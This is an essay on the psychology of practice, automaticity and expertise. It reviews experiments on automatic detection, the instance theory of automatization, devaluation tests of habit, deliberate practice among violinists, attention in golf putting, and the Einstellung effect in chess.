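Everyone can already tell digits from letters, so Shiffrin and Schneider also trained four new people on letters alone. The targets came from nine consonants in one half of the alphabet, and the distractors from nine in the other half. Over 1,500 trials, the share of targets detected rose from just over 50 percent to about 90 percent. People said they kept rehearsing the target letters for about the first 600 trials and then no longer needed to. After the 1,500 trials and another 600 at a faster pace, Shiffrin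 and Schneider swapped the two sets of letters and told the participants.

Detection fell well below the level at which these people had started. They needed about 2,100 trials to get back to 90 percent, compared with about 900 the first time. If their training had simply become useless, they should have performed like beginners. Shiffrin and Schneider suggest that the old targets still drew attention. In another of their experiments, which supports this explanation, a former target in a place people were supposed to ignore often made them miss a real target elsewhere.

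The swap disrupted performance more after longer practice. Shiffrin and Schneider also swapped digits and consonants for people who had done roughly 20,000 trials in earlier studies. These people all predicted that the swap would make no difference, but their chance of detecting two targets in the same trial fell from about 80 percent to about 20 percent, and automatic detection hadn't begun to return after 30 blocks of practice. They did better when each frame lasted twice as long, apparently by deliberately looking for "any digit" or "any letter". Swapping character sets in the varied condition had almost no effect on the same people, so the rigidity seems to depend on consistent practice, not just on a lot of it.

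Later researchers found a similar drop in performance with words. According to *Effects of repeated testing in a pen-and-paper test of selective attention (FAIR-2)*, people in these studies searched for words from a given category for ten days, then did worse when targets and distractors changed roles.

These people knew the new rule and tried to follow it from the first trial, but one part of their skill persisted, so that certain letters still drew their attention.

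### Stored answers in a race

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, attributes automatic performance to memory. A child who adds 4 and 3 at first counts up to 7. Each time, she stores a record of the sum, and eventually she remembers the answer before she could finish counting.

Logan assumes that paying attention to something both stores a record of it and retrieves the earlier records. Each encounter leaves a separate record of the person's goal, the thing encountered, how the person interpreted it and the response. The next time, all the records race against one another and against the step-by-step method, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. Neither the step-by-step method nor the retrieval of any single record gets faster, but as records accumulate, the fastest one tends to finish sooner.

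This explains a regularity that psychologists have found in tasks from rolling cigars to proving geometry theorems. Practice speeds people up a lot at first and then less and less, roughly following a power law:

time per trial = a + b × N^(−c)

The power law of practice gives the time taken on trial N as a + bN^(−c), where a is the shortest time the task can take, b is the time that practice can remove, and c is the rate of learning. If a is 400 milliseconds, b is 800 milliseconds and c is 0.5, the first trial takes 1,200 milliseconds, the 4th takes 800, the 16th takes 600 and the 64th takes 500. The removable part of the time halves each time the number of trials quadruples.

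The race produces this pattern because of how the records' chances combine. Suppose the chance that a single record has come to mind grows with the square of the time, so that it is 1 percent after 100 milliseconds and 4 percent after 200. With one record, the chance of still having no answer after 200 milliseconds is 96 percent. With four records, that chance is already down to about 96 percent after 100 milliseconds, because 0.99⁴ is about 0.96. The same match holds at other short times, so quadrupling the records halves the retrieval time, which gives c = 0.5. If the chance grew with the cube of the time, halving the retrieval time would take eight times as many records, and c would be one third.

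The argument applies to all the retrieval times, so their spread should shrink at the same rate as their average. Logan predicted this and confirmed it in four experiments.

The same race determines how often memory beats the step-by-step method. If the method were exactly as fast as retrieving a single record, it would win one race in sixteen against fifteen records. Logan simulated methods and memories of various speeds and found that, on average, the method won 21 percent of races after 16 presentations and 16 percent after 32. When retrieval was slow, the method still won about a quarter of races after 32 presentations.

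Other researchers have questioned whether people calculate and retrieve answers from memory at the same time. In 1997 Timothy Rickard trained people on invented arithmetic problems, and they had switched completely to memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem. Their response times followed one power law while they calculated and another once they remembered, but no single power law fit the whole course of practice. Rickard concluded that people use one strategy at a time. Delaney, Reder and Staszewski (1998) also found, in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement*, that the power law applies to each strategy separately. This counts against Logan's race model, but both sides agree that practice replaces calculation with remembered answers.

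On Logan's account, people can still control automatic performance. They retrieve records made under the same goal, and they can decide not to use what they retrieve. They can also go back to the original method, as adults who know their sums can still count. Skilled typists can stop within about a keystroke of noticing an error. But the theory also predicts that practice will help little with new problems, because people have stored answers to particular problems.

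### Removing the payoff

Neither line of research shows whether practised people still care what their actions lead to. Adams and Dickinson designed the devaluation test to find that out in rats. In the procedure that de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, hungry rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then make the food unattractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the food with nausea. Finally, they return the rats to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, so the rats can't learn during the test that pressing leads to food they don't want. A rat will press less only if it remembers that the lever delivered pellets and takes into account that it no longer wants them.

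After moderate training, rats press less for the unattractive food. After extensive training they keep pressing, and psychologists call this persistence a habit. But rats that could choose between two responses during training kept adjusting their behaviour to the value of the outcome, even after a lot of practice.

For years the only evidence that long practice did the same to people came from a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues. In it, 31 people lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons to earn two kinds of snack, for either one day or three. Then they ate one of the snacks until they had had enough of it. In the test that followed, those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one.

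De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through practice, with about 300 people in all. In two experiments, people pressed a foot pedal to avoid a shock or a loud noise. The researchers then disconnected the electrode or removed the earpiece on one side. In a third, people earned coins worth points, and some coins later took points away instead. The last two experiments closely copied Tricomi's. In one of these, the three-day group averaged 8,642 presses during training and the one-day group averaged 1,897, but both groups cut back about equally on pressing for the snack they were full of. Longer practice didn't make people less sensitive to the outcome in any of the five experiments.

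These failures are good evidence that a few days of simple practice don't reliably make people ignore outcomes. They are weaker evidence about habits that take longer to form. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit. They also describe an experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room.

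The test is also hard to interpret because it doesn't distinguish habit from a failure to keep track of goals. In all five experiments, people still responded somewhat for things they no longer had reason to want, which could mean either. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues that a weak devaluation can also make a purposeful action look like a habit. For example, someone who has just eaten a bowl of chocolates may keep responding for more because she would still like a few.

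Researchers have since had more success outside the laboratory. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game in which longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. But the people who engaged most with the game, and so had the most practice and the most rewards, were more likely to remain sensitive. If that finding holds up, the amount of practice alone doesn't determine whether people keep repeating an action after its reward loses value.

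### Habits that appear in a hurry

People may form habits easily but usually stop themselves before acting on them. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) trained 22 people to press a particular key for each of four unfamiliar symbols. After 4,000 trials over four days, they swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. People needed 44 trials on average to learn the new arrangement, compared with 40 when they had barely practised the old one, so by this measure four days of practice had not created a habit.

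Then the researchers controlled how long people had to prepare each response. People heard four evenly spaced tones and pressed a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared between 0 and 1.2 seconds before that last tone. With less than 0.3 seconds, they could only guess. With 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the old key, and with more time they mostly pressed the new one. When they had barely practised the old arrangement, they did not tend to press the old key.

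Hardwick and colleagues conclude that seeing the symbol makes people prepare the old response but does not make them carry it out. The correct response takes longer to select, and then replaces the old one. The habit shows only if the person has to act after the old response is prepared and before the correct one replaces it.

Fourteen other people trained for 20 days, or 20,000 trials. They needed 76 trials to learn the new arrangement and made more errors from habit, mostly on fast responses. But when Hardwick and colleagues controlled the preparation time, they prepared the correct new response about as quickly as people with four days of practice. The extra errors seem to have come mainly from speed. The old response was ready sooner and people were used to answering quickly, so they were more likely to give the old response.

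This experiment changed which key was correct but not the reason for pressing one, and that difference may matter a great deal. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* compared the two kinds of change directly. Time pressure brought out old responses when the keys had changed, but not when the outcome had lost its value. When the outcome had lost its value, responses that looked habitual became more common when people had more time. Time-pressure experiments therefore show that people keep an old link between a cue and a movement, but not yet that they keep an old sense of what is worth having.

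### Choosing goals by habit

Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, propose that people often choose a goal by habit and then plan flexibly how to reach it. This saves effort because people who already have a goal can ignore most possible actions.

A hypothetical example shows how one could detect such a habit. A woman sets off for a café and finds a 20-dollar note on the pavement. The next day she starts from a different part of town, so she can't repeat yesterday's route. If the find still makes her more likely to head for the café, it has strengthened the goal of going there and not just a series of turns. She knows the money had nothing to do with the café, so if she chose goals only by working out their consequences, she would ignore it.

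Cushman and Morris found signs of habitual goal choice in a task with sequences of decisions. In *Habits of thought*, Morris (2022) reports that people keep setting a goal that once brought a reward, even when they know the reward is now irrelevant, and keep thinking of options that were rewarded before. But when people chose among practised sequences of button presses, Morris found no such habit, and they selected the sequences by planning.

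This is the most relevant experiment in the section for cached instrumental values. Someone with a habitual goal can be very good at recomputing how to reach it, so her behaviour will look flexible in every respect except the goal itself, which is out of date. If a street on the way to the café is closed, she will find another route, but that doesn't show that she has reconsidered whether to go.

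### How experience slows revision

Suppose an action has paid 10 on each of 100 trials and then stops paying. How quickly a person's estimate of its value falls depends on how she updates it. If the estimate is the average of everything she has received, it takes another 100 trials to fall to 5 (1,000 divided by 200). With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, as in the supermarket example, it falls below 5 after 7 trials. If she recomputes the value, it drops to zero at once.

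| How the person sets the value | Trials to halve it after 10 paid trials | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past payoffs | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Fixed learning rate of 0.1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Recomputation | None | None | None |

Only averaging makes experienced people slower to revise. It uses the same update rule, but with a learning rate that keeps shrinking, to about 0.01 after 100 trials. This is sensible when payoffs are noisy but the world is stable, because a long record gives a better estimate than the last few trials. It is a serious handicap when the world changes. If a commander has met a certain kind of fire five times a year for 20 years and his usual method then stops working, averaging would take another 20 years to halve the value he assigns to it. A fixed rate of 0.1 would take less than a year and a half.

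People probably fall somewhere in between. In *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world*, Pauli and colleagues describe a model of habit in which the learning rate falls as a person experiences stable conditions. With practice, such a learner would become harder to correct, though it might become easier to correct again if surprises raised the learning rate.

The practice experiments don't show which rule people follow, because they mostly measure responses, not values. Shiffrin and Schneider's results resemble averaging, since people with 2,100 trials of practice eventually recovered, while people with about 20,000 hadn't begun to recover after 30 blocks. In the phone game, however, the most practised players adjusted best. Someone with long experience may have a stored value that changes slowly but still understand the situation well enough to recompute it when it matters.

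### Fast skills and habits

Someone has a fast skill if practice has made her quick and accurate with little effort. By the devaluation test, she has a habit if she keeps acting after the result has lost its value. This persistence can be brief. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) give the example of a professor who walks up to the usual entrance of his office building although he knows it is closed for renovation, then notices his mistake and goes to another door.

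The experiments suggest that skill and habit can develop separately. In Hardwick's study, people kept getting faster with practice, while a model in which the old response was either always or never prepared was enough to explain the habit. In one of de Wit's experiments, people who had trained for three days were more likely than those who had trained for one to say they pressed without having to consciously remember to, but they were just as ready to stop pressing for a snack they no longer wanted. So an action can feel automatic even when the person would stop as soon as it was no longer worthwhile.

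Most research on experts measures fast skill but not habit, because the experiments don't remove the reason for acting. To test whether a grandmaster's quick moves are also habits, a researcher could tell him that the player who gets checkmated now wins, then count how often he still defends his king.

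## Deliberate practice, plateaus and attention in skilled performance

The people in these practice experiments trained for days or weeks on tasks that meant little to them, whereas a concert violinist trains for decades and badly wants to improve. Researchers disagree about whether a skill like hers becomes as automatic as a trained key press, or whether reaching the highest level depends partly on preventing that.

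### Experts who don't decide

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, gave the best-known version of the first view. In a 1986 book they described five stages of skill. A novice driver changes gear at the speed the instructor specified. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver picks a goal and plans how to reach it. A proficient driver sees immediately what matters in a situation but still has to work out what to do about it. An expert also sees what to do, without having to choose.

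The Dreyfuses wrote that, when things go normally, "experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions, they do what normally works". According to *Unconscious Intelligence in the Skilled Control of Expert Action* (Ivy, 2023), Hubert Dreyfus later went further. He granted that experts can step back and reflect, but thought they couldn't do so without disrupting their performance.

The psychologist Anders Ericsson objected to the first claim in *Deliberate Practice and Acquisition of Expert Performance* (2008). He points out that almost anyone can treat a healthy adult's cold, so routine cases can't show what experts do differently. He argues that researchers should study difficult cases, where some people reliably do better than their colleagues and the best performers can usually report what they were thinking. Cokely and Feltz (2014), in *Expert intuition*, take a middle position, arguing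 that proven experts have accurate intuitions, built by long practice, and can deliberate on them when a situation isn't routine.

Much of this is compatible with the Dreyfuses' account of normal conditions. The sharper disagreement is over how automatic performance affects a person's skill in the long run.

### Arrested development

Most people who take up driving or tennis reach an acceptable level in less than 50 hours. They make few obvious mistakes and the activity takes less effort, but according to Ericsson they lose conscious control over parts of it and can no longer make specific adjustments. After that, more experience doesn't improve their performance, which he calls arrested development. *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice* (Ericsson, 2006) argues that future experts avoid this by constantly setting themselves goals they can't yet meet, and that some established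 experts later stop doing so and their performance becomes automatic too early.

On this account, people keep improving through deliberate practice, which is effortful training aimed at specific weaknesses, with feedback. A tennis player may hit few backhand volleys in a match, so playing more matches won't improve them. A coach can feed her easy ones, then harder ones, and then work them into rallies. Chess players can do something similar alone by going through a published game between masters, choosing a move at each turn and then looking at what the master played. If the moves differ, the player tries to find out what he overlooked. This exercise is relevant to stored judgments because it regularly gives him a reason to doubt one that had seemed fine.

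Ericsson first cites cases where long experience did little to improve performance. In blind tastings, wine experts describe wines only slightly better than regular wine drinkers, and the length of clinical psychologists' experience is unrelated to their success with patients. Among college students, the amount of daily typing is essentially unrelated to typing speed, but special training and efforts to type faster do predict it. Typists improve by pushing themselves to type 10 to 20 percent faster than normal, perhaps because this makes them look further ahead in the text.

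These findings show that experience alone isn't enough, but they don't show that automaticity is what holds people back. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for good intuition suggest that the psychologists may simply get too little clear feedback. Plateaus can also be partly an illusion. Under the power law of practice, with a learning rate of 0.5, the time that practice can still cut from a task shrinks by less than 5 percent between the 10,000th trial and the 11,000th, so someone improving exactly as the law predicts would look stuck.

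### The Berlin violinists

Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer published the most famous study of deliberate practice in 1993. Professors at the Music Academy of West Berlin identified violin students who might become international soloists, and ten of them took part. The researchers compared these ten with ten good violinists from the same department and ten students from the music education department, which had lower admission standards. They called the last group the music teachers, after their likely careers.

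Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since taking up the violin. The researchers multiplied these figures by the weeks in a year and added them up. By age 18, the best violinists had practised an average of 7,410 hours, the good ones 5,301 and the music teachers 3,420.

Few people can remember how much they practised at nine, so the researchers also had the students keep a diary for a week. The students' estimates for a typical current week were about five hours higher than their diaries, but all three groups overestimated by a similar amount, and students with higher estimates generally did practise more. The diaries are therefore a reasonable check on estimates of recent practice, but a much weaker one on estimates of childhood practice. This weakness matters because the best and the good violinists both recorded about 24 hours a week of practice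 alone, compared with 9 for the music teachers, and the difference between the top two groups was in the practice they remembered from years earlier.

### Later counts of practice hours

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study in Cleveland with 13 violinists in each group. The interviewers didn't know who was in which group, and the violinists didn't know that there were groups. The 1993 report doesn't indicate that the Berlin interviewers were unaware of the students' levels, so they could have unintentionally influenced the answers.

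By 18, the best violinists in Cleveland had practised for 8,224 hours on average, the good ones for 9,844 and the less accomplished ones for 4,558. The difference between the top two groups could easily be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what Ericsson's theory predicts. The best violinists were also currently practising less than the good ones, at about 23 hours a week against 31. Group differences accounted for 26 percent of the variation in accumulated hours, compared with 48 percent in Ericsson's Berlin study. The estimates are rough because there were only 39 violinists, and individuals varied widely. Totals within the good group ranged from 3,120 hours to 21,268. Gobet and Campitelli found in 2007 that chess masters varied as much, with some having practised for little more than 3,000 hours and others for more than 23,000.

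The largest test combined 157 results from more than 11,000 people. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions*, calculated how much of the variance in performance went with the amount of deliberate practice. Such percentages are hard to picture, so it helps to convert them into odds. If practice and performance both follow bell curves with a correlation of r, then

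chance that someone with above-average practice also performs above average = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| Field | Variance explained by practice | Chance of above-average performance given above-average practice |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 67% |
| Music | 21% | 65% |
| Sports | 18% | 64% |
| Education | 4% | 56% |
| Professions | under 1% | at most 53% |

With no relation, the chance would be 50 percent. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2018) published a *Corrigendum* to this study, and Macnamara and Maitra later give the average correlation for music as 0.48, which raises the share of variance explained by practice to about 23 percent. *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* (Macnamara, 2016) attributes some of the unexplained variance to errors in measuring practice. When an estimate for chess and music allows for such errors, the explained share is about a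 third. Practice did not reliably distinguish among athletes at national level or above.

Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2015) note in *Rethinking Expertise* that a correlation between practice and skill does not show that the practice caused the skill. A child who makes quick progress on the violin may want to play more. But training studies leave little doubt that long practice causes large gains. One man, known as S.F., practised remembering strings of digits for more than a year and a half and went from seven digits to almost 80. He used increasingly elaborate strategies, such as treating groups of digits as running times.

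This literature is about how much practice matters. It does not measure how much people had stored, how much they deliberated, or how readily they would drop a stored judgment. A violinist with 8,000 hours of practice may attend to every bow stroke or to none. The Dreyfuses also thought that expertise takes long experience, so they could have accepted the Berlin results. Ericsson could be wrong about the number of hours and still be right that top performers resist automaticity. To test that claim, researchers have to look at what skilled people attend to.

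### Watching one's own swing

In 2001, Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked golfers to describe their last putt in writing, in enough detail for a friend to repeat it. Experts listed about two fewer steps of body mechanics than novices did, which Beilock and Carr took as a sign that skilled putting no longer needs step-by-step attention. They also trained 54 novices to study choking, a skilled person's failure under pressure, as Scientific American reported. Training in front of a camera, with the prospect of a golf professional's criticism, protected people from choking, but training with a distracting second task didn't. Beilock and Carr concluded that people choke because pressure makes them attend to movements that would otherwise run by themselves. *Choking Under Pressure* describes a rival explanation, in which pressure makes people worry, leaving them less attention for the task. If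 that explanation is right, choking isn't evidence that thinking about a skill harms performance.

A year later, *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*, by Beilock, Carr and colleagues, reported a more direct test. Twenty-one experienced golfers putted at a target from up to a metre and a half away. During practice, the ball stopped an average of 15.1 centimetres from the target. When the golfers had to listen for a particular tone as they putted, the average was 13.7 centimetres, which was not reliably different. When they had to say "stop" at the exact moment the club finished its swing, it rose to 19.4 centimetres.

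The researchers then timed 20 right-footed people dribbling a football between cones. Half were novices and half had played competitively for at least eight years. In one condition the players had to keep track of which side of the foot was touching the ball, and in the other they listened for a word.

| Seconds to finish the course | Practice | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|---|
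| Experienced players, right foot | 6.9 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| Experienced players, left foot | 7.9 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Novices, right foot | 10.3 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| Novices, left foot | 11.0 | 9.3 | 10.5 |

Practice always came first, so warming up may explain a little of the later improvement, but the order of the other two conditions varied. Attending to the foot slowed experienced players only when they used their better foot, and it helped them when they used their weaker left foot. The effect therefore seems to depend on how well practised the movement is, not on what kind of person is making it. In *Haste does not always make waste*, Beilock, Bertenthal and colleagues found the same reversal in golf, where novices putted better when they attended to the stroke and experts putted better when something distracted them.

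These experiments are good evidence that attention can disrupt a practised movement, but the researchers told people what to attend to, and chose things a player wouldn't normally want to know. The golfers had to notice when the swing ended, after they had already hit the ball. When John Toner and Aidan Moran let expert golfers decide what to correct in their technique, the golfers' putting didn't suffer. So Hubert Dreyfus's second claim holds for some kinds of attention but apparently not for others.

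### Planning the putt and moving the club

In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson used a different method to find out what golfers think about. They asked 52 student golfers to say their thoughts aloud as they putted, without explaining them. They object to having golfers describe a putt for a friend because it produces a list of what the golfer did, most of which an onlooker could have written.

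The better golfers reported more thoughts per putt than the weaker ones (5.97 versus 4.08). They also spoke more about strategy, such as the distance and how hard to hit the ball. Longer putts prompted more thoughts, especially among the better golfers. Golfers reported fewer thoughts when they repeated a putt from the same spot. This is a problem for earlier experiments, because some had golfers take dozens of putts first, while in a competition every putt comes from a new place.

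One weakness is that the experimenter knew which group each golfer belonged to and might have encouraged the better ones to talk. A more important problem is that better planning by skilled golfers does not distinguish Ericsson's account from theories of automaticity, which also predict it, as Arsal and colleagues acknowledge. The theories differ on whether skilled people keep control of the mechanics of the stroke, as Ericsson claims, or let it go. The two groups did not reliably differ in their number of thoughts about mechanics, and both averaged less than one per putt.

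This pattern fits a third view at least as well. In 2016 the philosophers Wayne Christensen and John Sutton and the psychologist Doris McIlwain proposed what they call meshed control. On their account, cognitive control stays with the strategic side of a task and withdraws from the mechanics, where the same action has fairly stable results. An experienced driver brakes in much the same way every time, which frees attention for the changing traffic. Automatic routines therefore leave experts more room to think, and experts can still take control of the mechanics when conditions require it. Barbara Montero, another philosopher, recommends that athletes avoid practising a routine so much that paying attention to it begins to interfere.

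Automatic actions may also be less rigid than this division implies. Ivy describes an experiment in which professional cricket batsmen had as little as 80 milliseconds to react to the ball, too little for a conscious decision, but still did better than novices. Ivy concludes that an automatic action can be sensitive to what the expert knows.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

The accounts make different predictions about changing a practised movement on request. If skill is fully automatic, experts should find this hard. If experts have kept control, they should do it more easily than less skilled people. On the meshed view, they should manage it but have less attention left for strategy. The evidence is mixed. Toner and Moran's golfers adjusted their technique without performing worse. But experienced golfers putted worse with a strangely shaped and weighted putter, whereas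 novices did about as well with it as with a normal one. Ericsson takes it as a sign of control that expert musicians can repeat a performance with much less variation than less skilled ones. A fixed routine would also produce consistent performances, so asking the musicians to play the piece differently would be a better test.

Arrested development is the claim that, over years, a skill becomes automatic and then stops improving because of it. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people and repeatedly measure both how good they are and how automatic their skill is, for example by how little a second task disturbs them. Those whose skill became automatic first should stop improving first. Researchers could also take typists who have stopped improving and train half of them at faster than their usual pace. If Ericsson is right, the trained typists should regain some control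 before they speed up. If they get faster while typing just as automatically as before, the practice helped for some other reason.

None of these studies made such observations. The golf and football experiments tested each person over a short period, and the violinist studies relied on participants' memories of their practice. The typing research comes closest, but it relates training to speed and doesn't measure automaticity. Ericsson's changing definitions also make the theory harder to test. Macnamara and Maitra document that he sometimes required a teacher to design deliberate practice and sometimes let performers design their own. In Cleveland, teacher-designed practice explained no more of the difference between violinists than solitary practice did. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) ask in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* whether the theory can be tested at all. The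 theory's claim about automaticity can be tested by measuring automaticity in people who are still improving and in people who have stopped.

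## Changed rules and misleading problems

Toner and Moran's golfers could adjust their technique without putting worse, but the hole, ball and rules of golf stayed the same. Experts face a harder test when part of what they have learned becomes wrong. Some researchers have created that situation by changing the rules of a game or introducing an unfamiliar tax law. Others have left the rules alone and set problems in which a familiar answer can keep experts from seeing a better one.

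### Losing more and falling below

In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players play a modified game against a computer. Some modifications were surface changes, which affected only how the game looked, and others were deep changes, which affected how it worked. Giving the suits new names, for example, would be a surface change. Letting the player of the lowest card, instead of the winner, lead the next round would be a deep change. According to Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), the experts had more trouble than the novices with deep changes, while the novices had more trouble with surface ones. But the experts still outplayed the novices in the modified game.

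Other writers tend to leave out that the experts stayed ahead when they retell the study. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, lists the study among cases in which novices outperform experts, although her description says only that the experts had a harder time adapting. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, cites it as evidence that human expertise is brittle and doesn't mention the experts' lead.

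An expert can lose more points than a novice under new rules and still play far better, as when the expert drops from 80 to 60 and the novice from 40 to 35. If a new rule lowered every player's score by a quarter, the expert would lose 20 points and the novice 10, although both had adapted equally well. The expert's higher starting score can't fully explain the bridge result, because it gives no reason why the kind of change should matter. The knowledge experts have stored seems a better explanation. Chi's physicists sorted problems by their governing law, while novices sorted them by the objects mentioned. If bridge players are similar, new names leave most of an expert's knowledge intact, while a new rule about who leads makes much of it wrong.

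Bilalić and colleagues object that a game with new rules is a different game, in which nobody is yet an expert. That is a fair reason not to call bridge experts inflexible at bridge, but it matters less when asking whether people drop a stored judgment once the facts that made it right have changed. In that respect a deep rule change resembles the devaluation test, except that the players keep getting results and can learn from them. An expert who plays badly for one evening and then recovers is much less rigid than one who plays badly for a year, so we need to know how quickly experts recover as well as how much they lose at first.

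The tax study comes closer to showing experts doing worse than novices. In *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning*, Marchant, Robinson and colleagues (1991) compared students in an introductory tax course with experienced practitioners from multinational accounting firms. Everyone read a decided case and then worked on a new problem. In the first experiment, people who had read a relevant case applied a little of its reasoning to the problem, experts about as much as novices. In two further experiments, the researchers tried to increase this transfer by having people process the earlier case in a way that suited the new problem and by giving them several cases. Transfer increased among novices but unexpectedly fell among experts.

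Marchant and colleagues examined the experts' answers and traced the problem to the more experienced practitioners, who had practised a rule so much that they applied it automatically. The help had brought that rule to mind. The less experienced practitioners responded as the researchers had predicted. Wiley explains that the new law disqualified certain standard business deductions, so the old habit was presumably to allow them. The researchers divided the experts by experience only after seeing a surprising result, so this explanation still needs a separate test.

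Wiley says that the expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply the new information correctly. In their summary, Marchant and colleagues claim only that the help lowered transfer among experts and raised it among novices. Since the two groups started out about equal on transfer, the experts probably ended up behind on that measure. But transfer measures only what a person gains from the earlier case, so experts could gain less from it than novices and still know far more tax law.

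Two other studies are often cited with these. Hecht and Proffitt found in 1995 that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. Wiley gave people three words and asked for a fourth that goes with all of them. With "plate", "stained" and "magnifying", the answer would be "glass", but a baseball fan may think of home plate and get stuck on "home". People who knew more about baseball did worse on these misleading items. Bilalić and colleagues point out that a bartender is an expert at serving drinks, not at judging angles, and that knowing baseball doesn't make anyone an expert at word puzzles. The studies show that strong associations can interfere with tasks outside a person's expertise, but they don't show experts failing at their own work.

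### A familiar answer that hides a better one

The Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar solution comes to mind and blocks a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. Suppose you have jugs that hold 15, 34 and 4 litres and need 11 litres. You could fill the largest jug and pour off 15 litres once and 4 litres twice, or you could fill the 15-litre jug and pour off 4. Luchins first gave people five puzzles that the long method solved. When the short method also worked on later puzzles, over 80 percent missed it. He then gave them a puzzle that only the short method could solve, and 64 percent failed it, compared with 5 percent of people who had not done the first five.

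People who have done five puzzles aren't experts, so Bilalić and colleagues studied chess players. Saariluoma had already found that players prefer a stereotyped win to a better, unusual one. When he moved a single piece so that the stereotyped win no longer worked, the share who found the better one rose from 11 to 69 percent. But most of his players were not very strong, and he had told them to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which discouraged them from looking further.

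Bilalić and colleagues gave much stronger players unlimited time and asked for the shortest win. The position contained a smothered mate, a famous pattern in which White gives up the queen to make an enemy piece block the king's escape. It took five moves, and a less familiar win took three. Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. All the grandmasters found the three-move win, but only half of the international masters, 18 percent of the masters and none of the candidate masters did. The researchers then moved a bishop to rule out the smothered mate, and everyone who had missed the three-move win found it.

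To measure the effect, they also gave weaker club players the position without the smothered mate. A second experiment used four tactical positions, in which players had to find the best move within five minutes. The table pairs experts who faced the familiar solution with weaker players who didn't.

| Experts, familiar solution present | Weaker players, familiar solution removed | Found the best solution: mate problem | Found the best solution: four tactical positions |
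|---|---|---|---|
| International masters (with grandmasters in the tactical positions) | Class A | 50% and 63% | 92% and 91% |
| Masters | Class B | 18% and 13% | 69% and 66% |
| Candidate masters | Class C | 0% and 0% | 35% and 47% |

The players in each pair are three standard deviations apart, or about 600 rating points, so the weaker one would normally score about 3 percent against the stronger. With the familiar solution on the board, the experts did about as well as these much weaker players, though on a handful of problems and not in whole games. The two zeros are also weak evidence, because a problem that nobody in either group solves can't show how far apart the groups are. The tactical positions are more informative. On those, the candidate masters did somewhat worse than average club players who had no familiar move to distract them.

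Experts don't expect this. Twelve other strong players who saw both solutions to the mate problem guessed that 86 percent of international masters, 74 percent of masters and 59 percent of candidate masters would find the shorter one. One of them told the researchers, "You'll have to find a harder problem than this." The problem is hard partly because the smothered mate does win the game, so a player who settles for it gets no sign of having missed a shorter one. Similarly, a fire commander who imagines a standard plan and sees that it will work gets no sign that a better plan exists.

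### What the players were looking at

The candidate masters said they had looked for a shorter win. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes an experiment that tracked the eyes of a new set of candidate masters as they worked on the same position. No one in the group that saw it with the smothered mate available found the shorter win, but everyone in the group that saw it with that mate ruled out did.

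The researchers had identified the squares that mattered only for the smothered mate and those that mattered only for the shorter win. While the first group believed they were searching for alternatives, they kept looking at the smothered-mate squares and seldom looked at the others. The second group divided their attention more evenly at first, then concentrated on the squares for the shorter win just before they announced it.

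Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the first idea directs attention toward whatever fits it, so a person can sincerely look for alternatives and still mostly re-examine the first idea. Gaze is only a rough guide to thought, since a player may stare at one square while thinking about another. But the players' reports could not have revealed this pattern, because the players said they were looking for alternatives. The researchers suggest that the same mechanism underlies many other errors, such as when radiologists find one abnormality on an X-ray and then miss others. That is plausible, but they support it mostly by analogy.

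The effect also wears off slowly. Experts who had first met the position with the smothered mate available did find the shorter win after the researchers ruled that mate out, but they took 78 seconds on average. Equally strong players who had never seen the earlier version took 37 seconds.

### Why the strongest players were caught least

Kilov writes that less experienced players, being less affected by the familiar pattern, found the better move that experts overlooked. Bilalić and colleagues found the opposite among the players they tested. Weaker players did well only when the researchers had removed the familiar solution. They did face the familiar solution on a fifth, much easier tactical position. Fewer than half of the average club players found the best move there, though all of them found it when the familiar solution was removed. Every expert found the best move even when the familiar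 solution was present.

In the mate problem, a gain of 100 rating points multiplied the odds of finding the shorter win by about 3.7. The fitted curve gives an average grandmaster a 64 percent chance, so the grandmasters' perfect record was probably due in part to luck or small numbers. Stronger players also clearly did better in the tactical positions. In some cases the strongest players saw the best move immediately and had nothing to overcome. When they didn't, international masters and grandmasters still found it in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 13 of 24 for masters and 11 of 32 for candidate masters.

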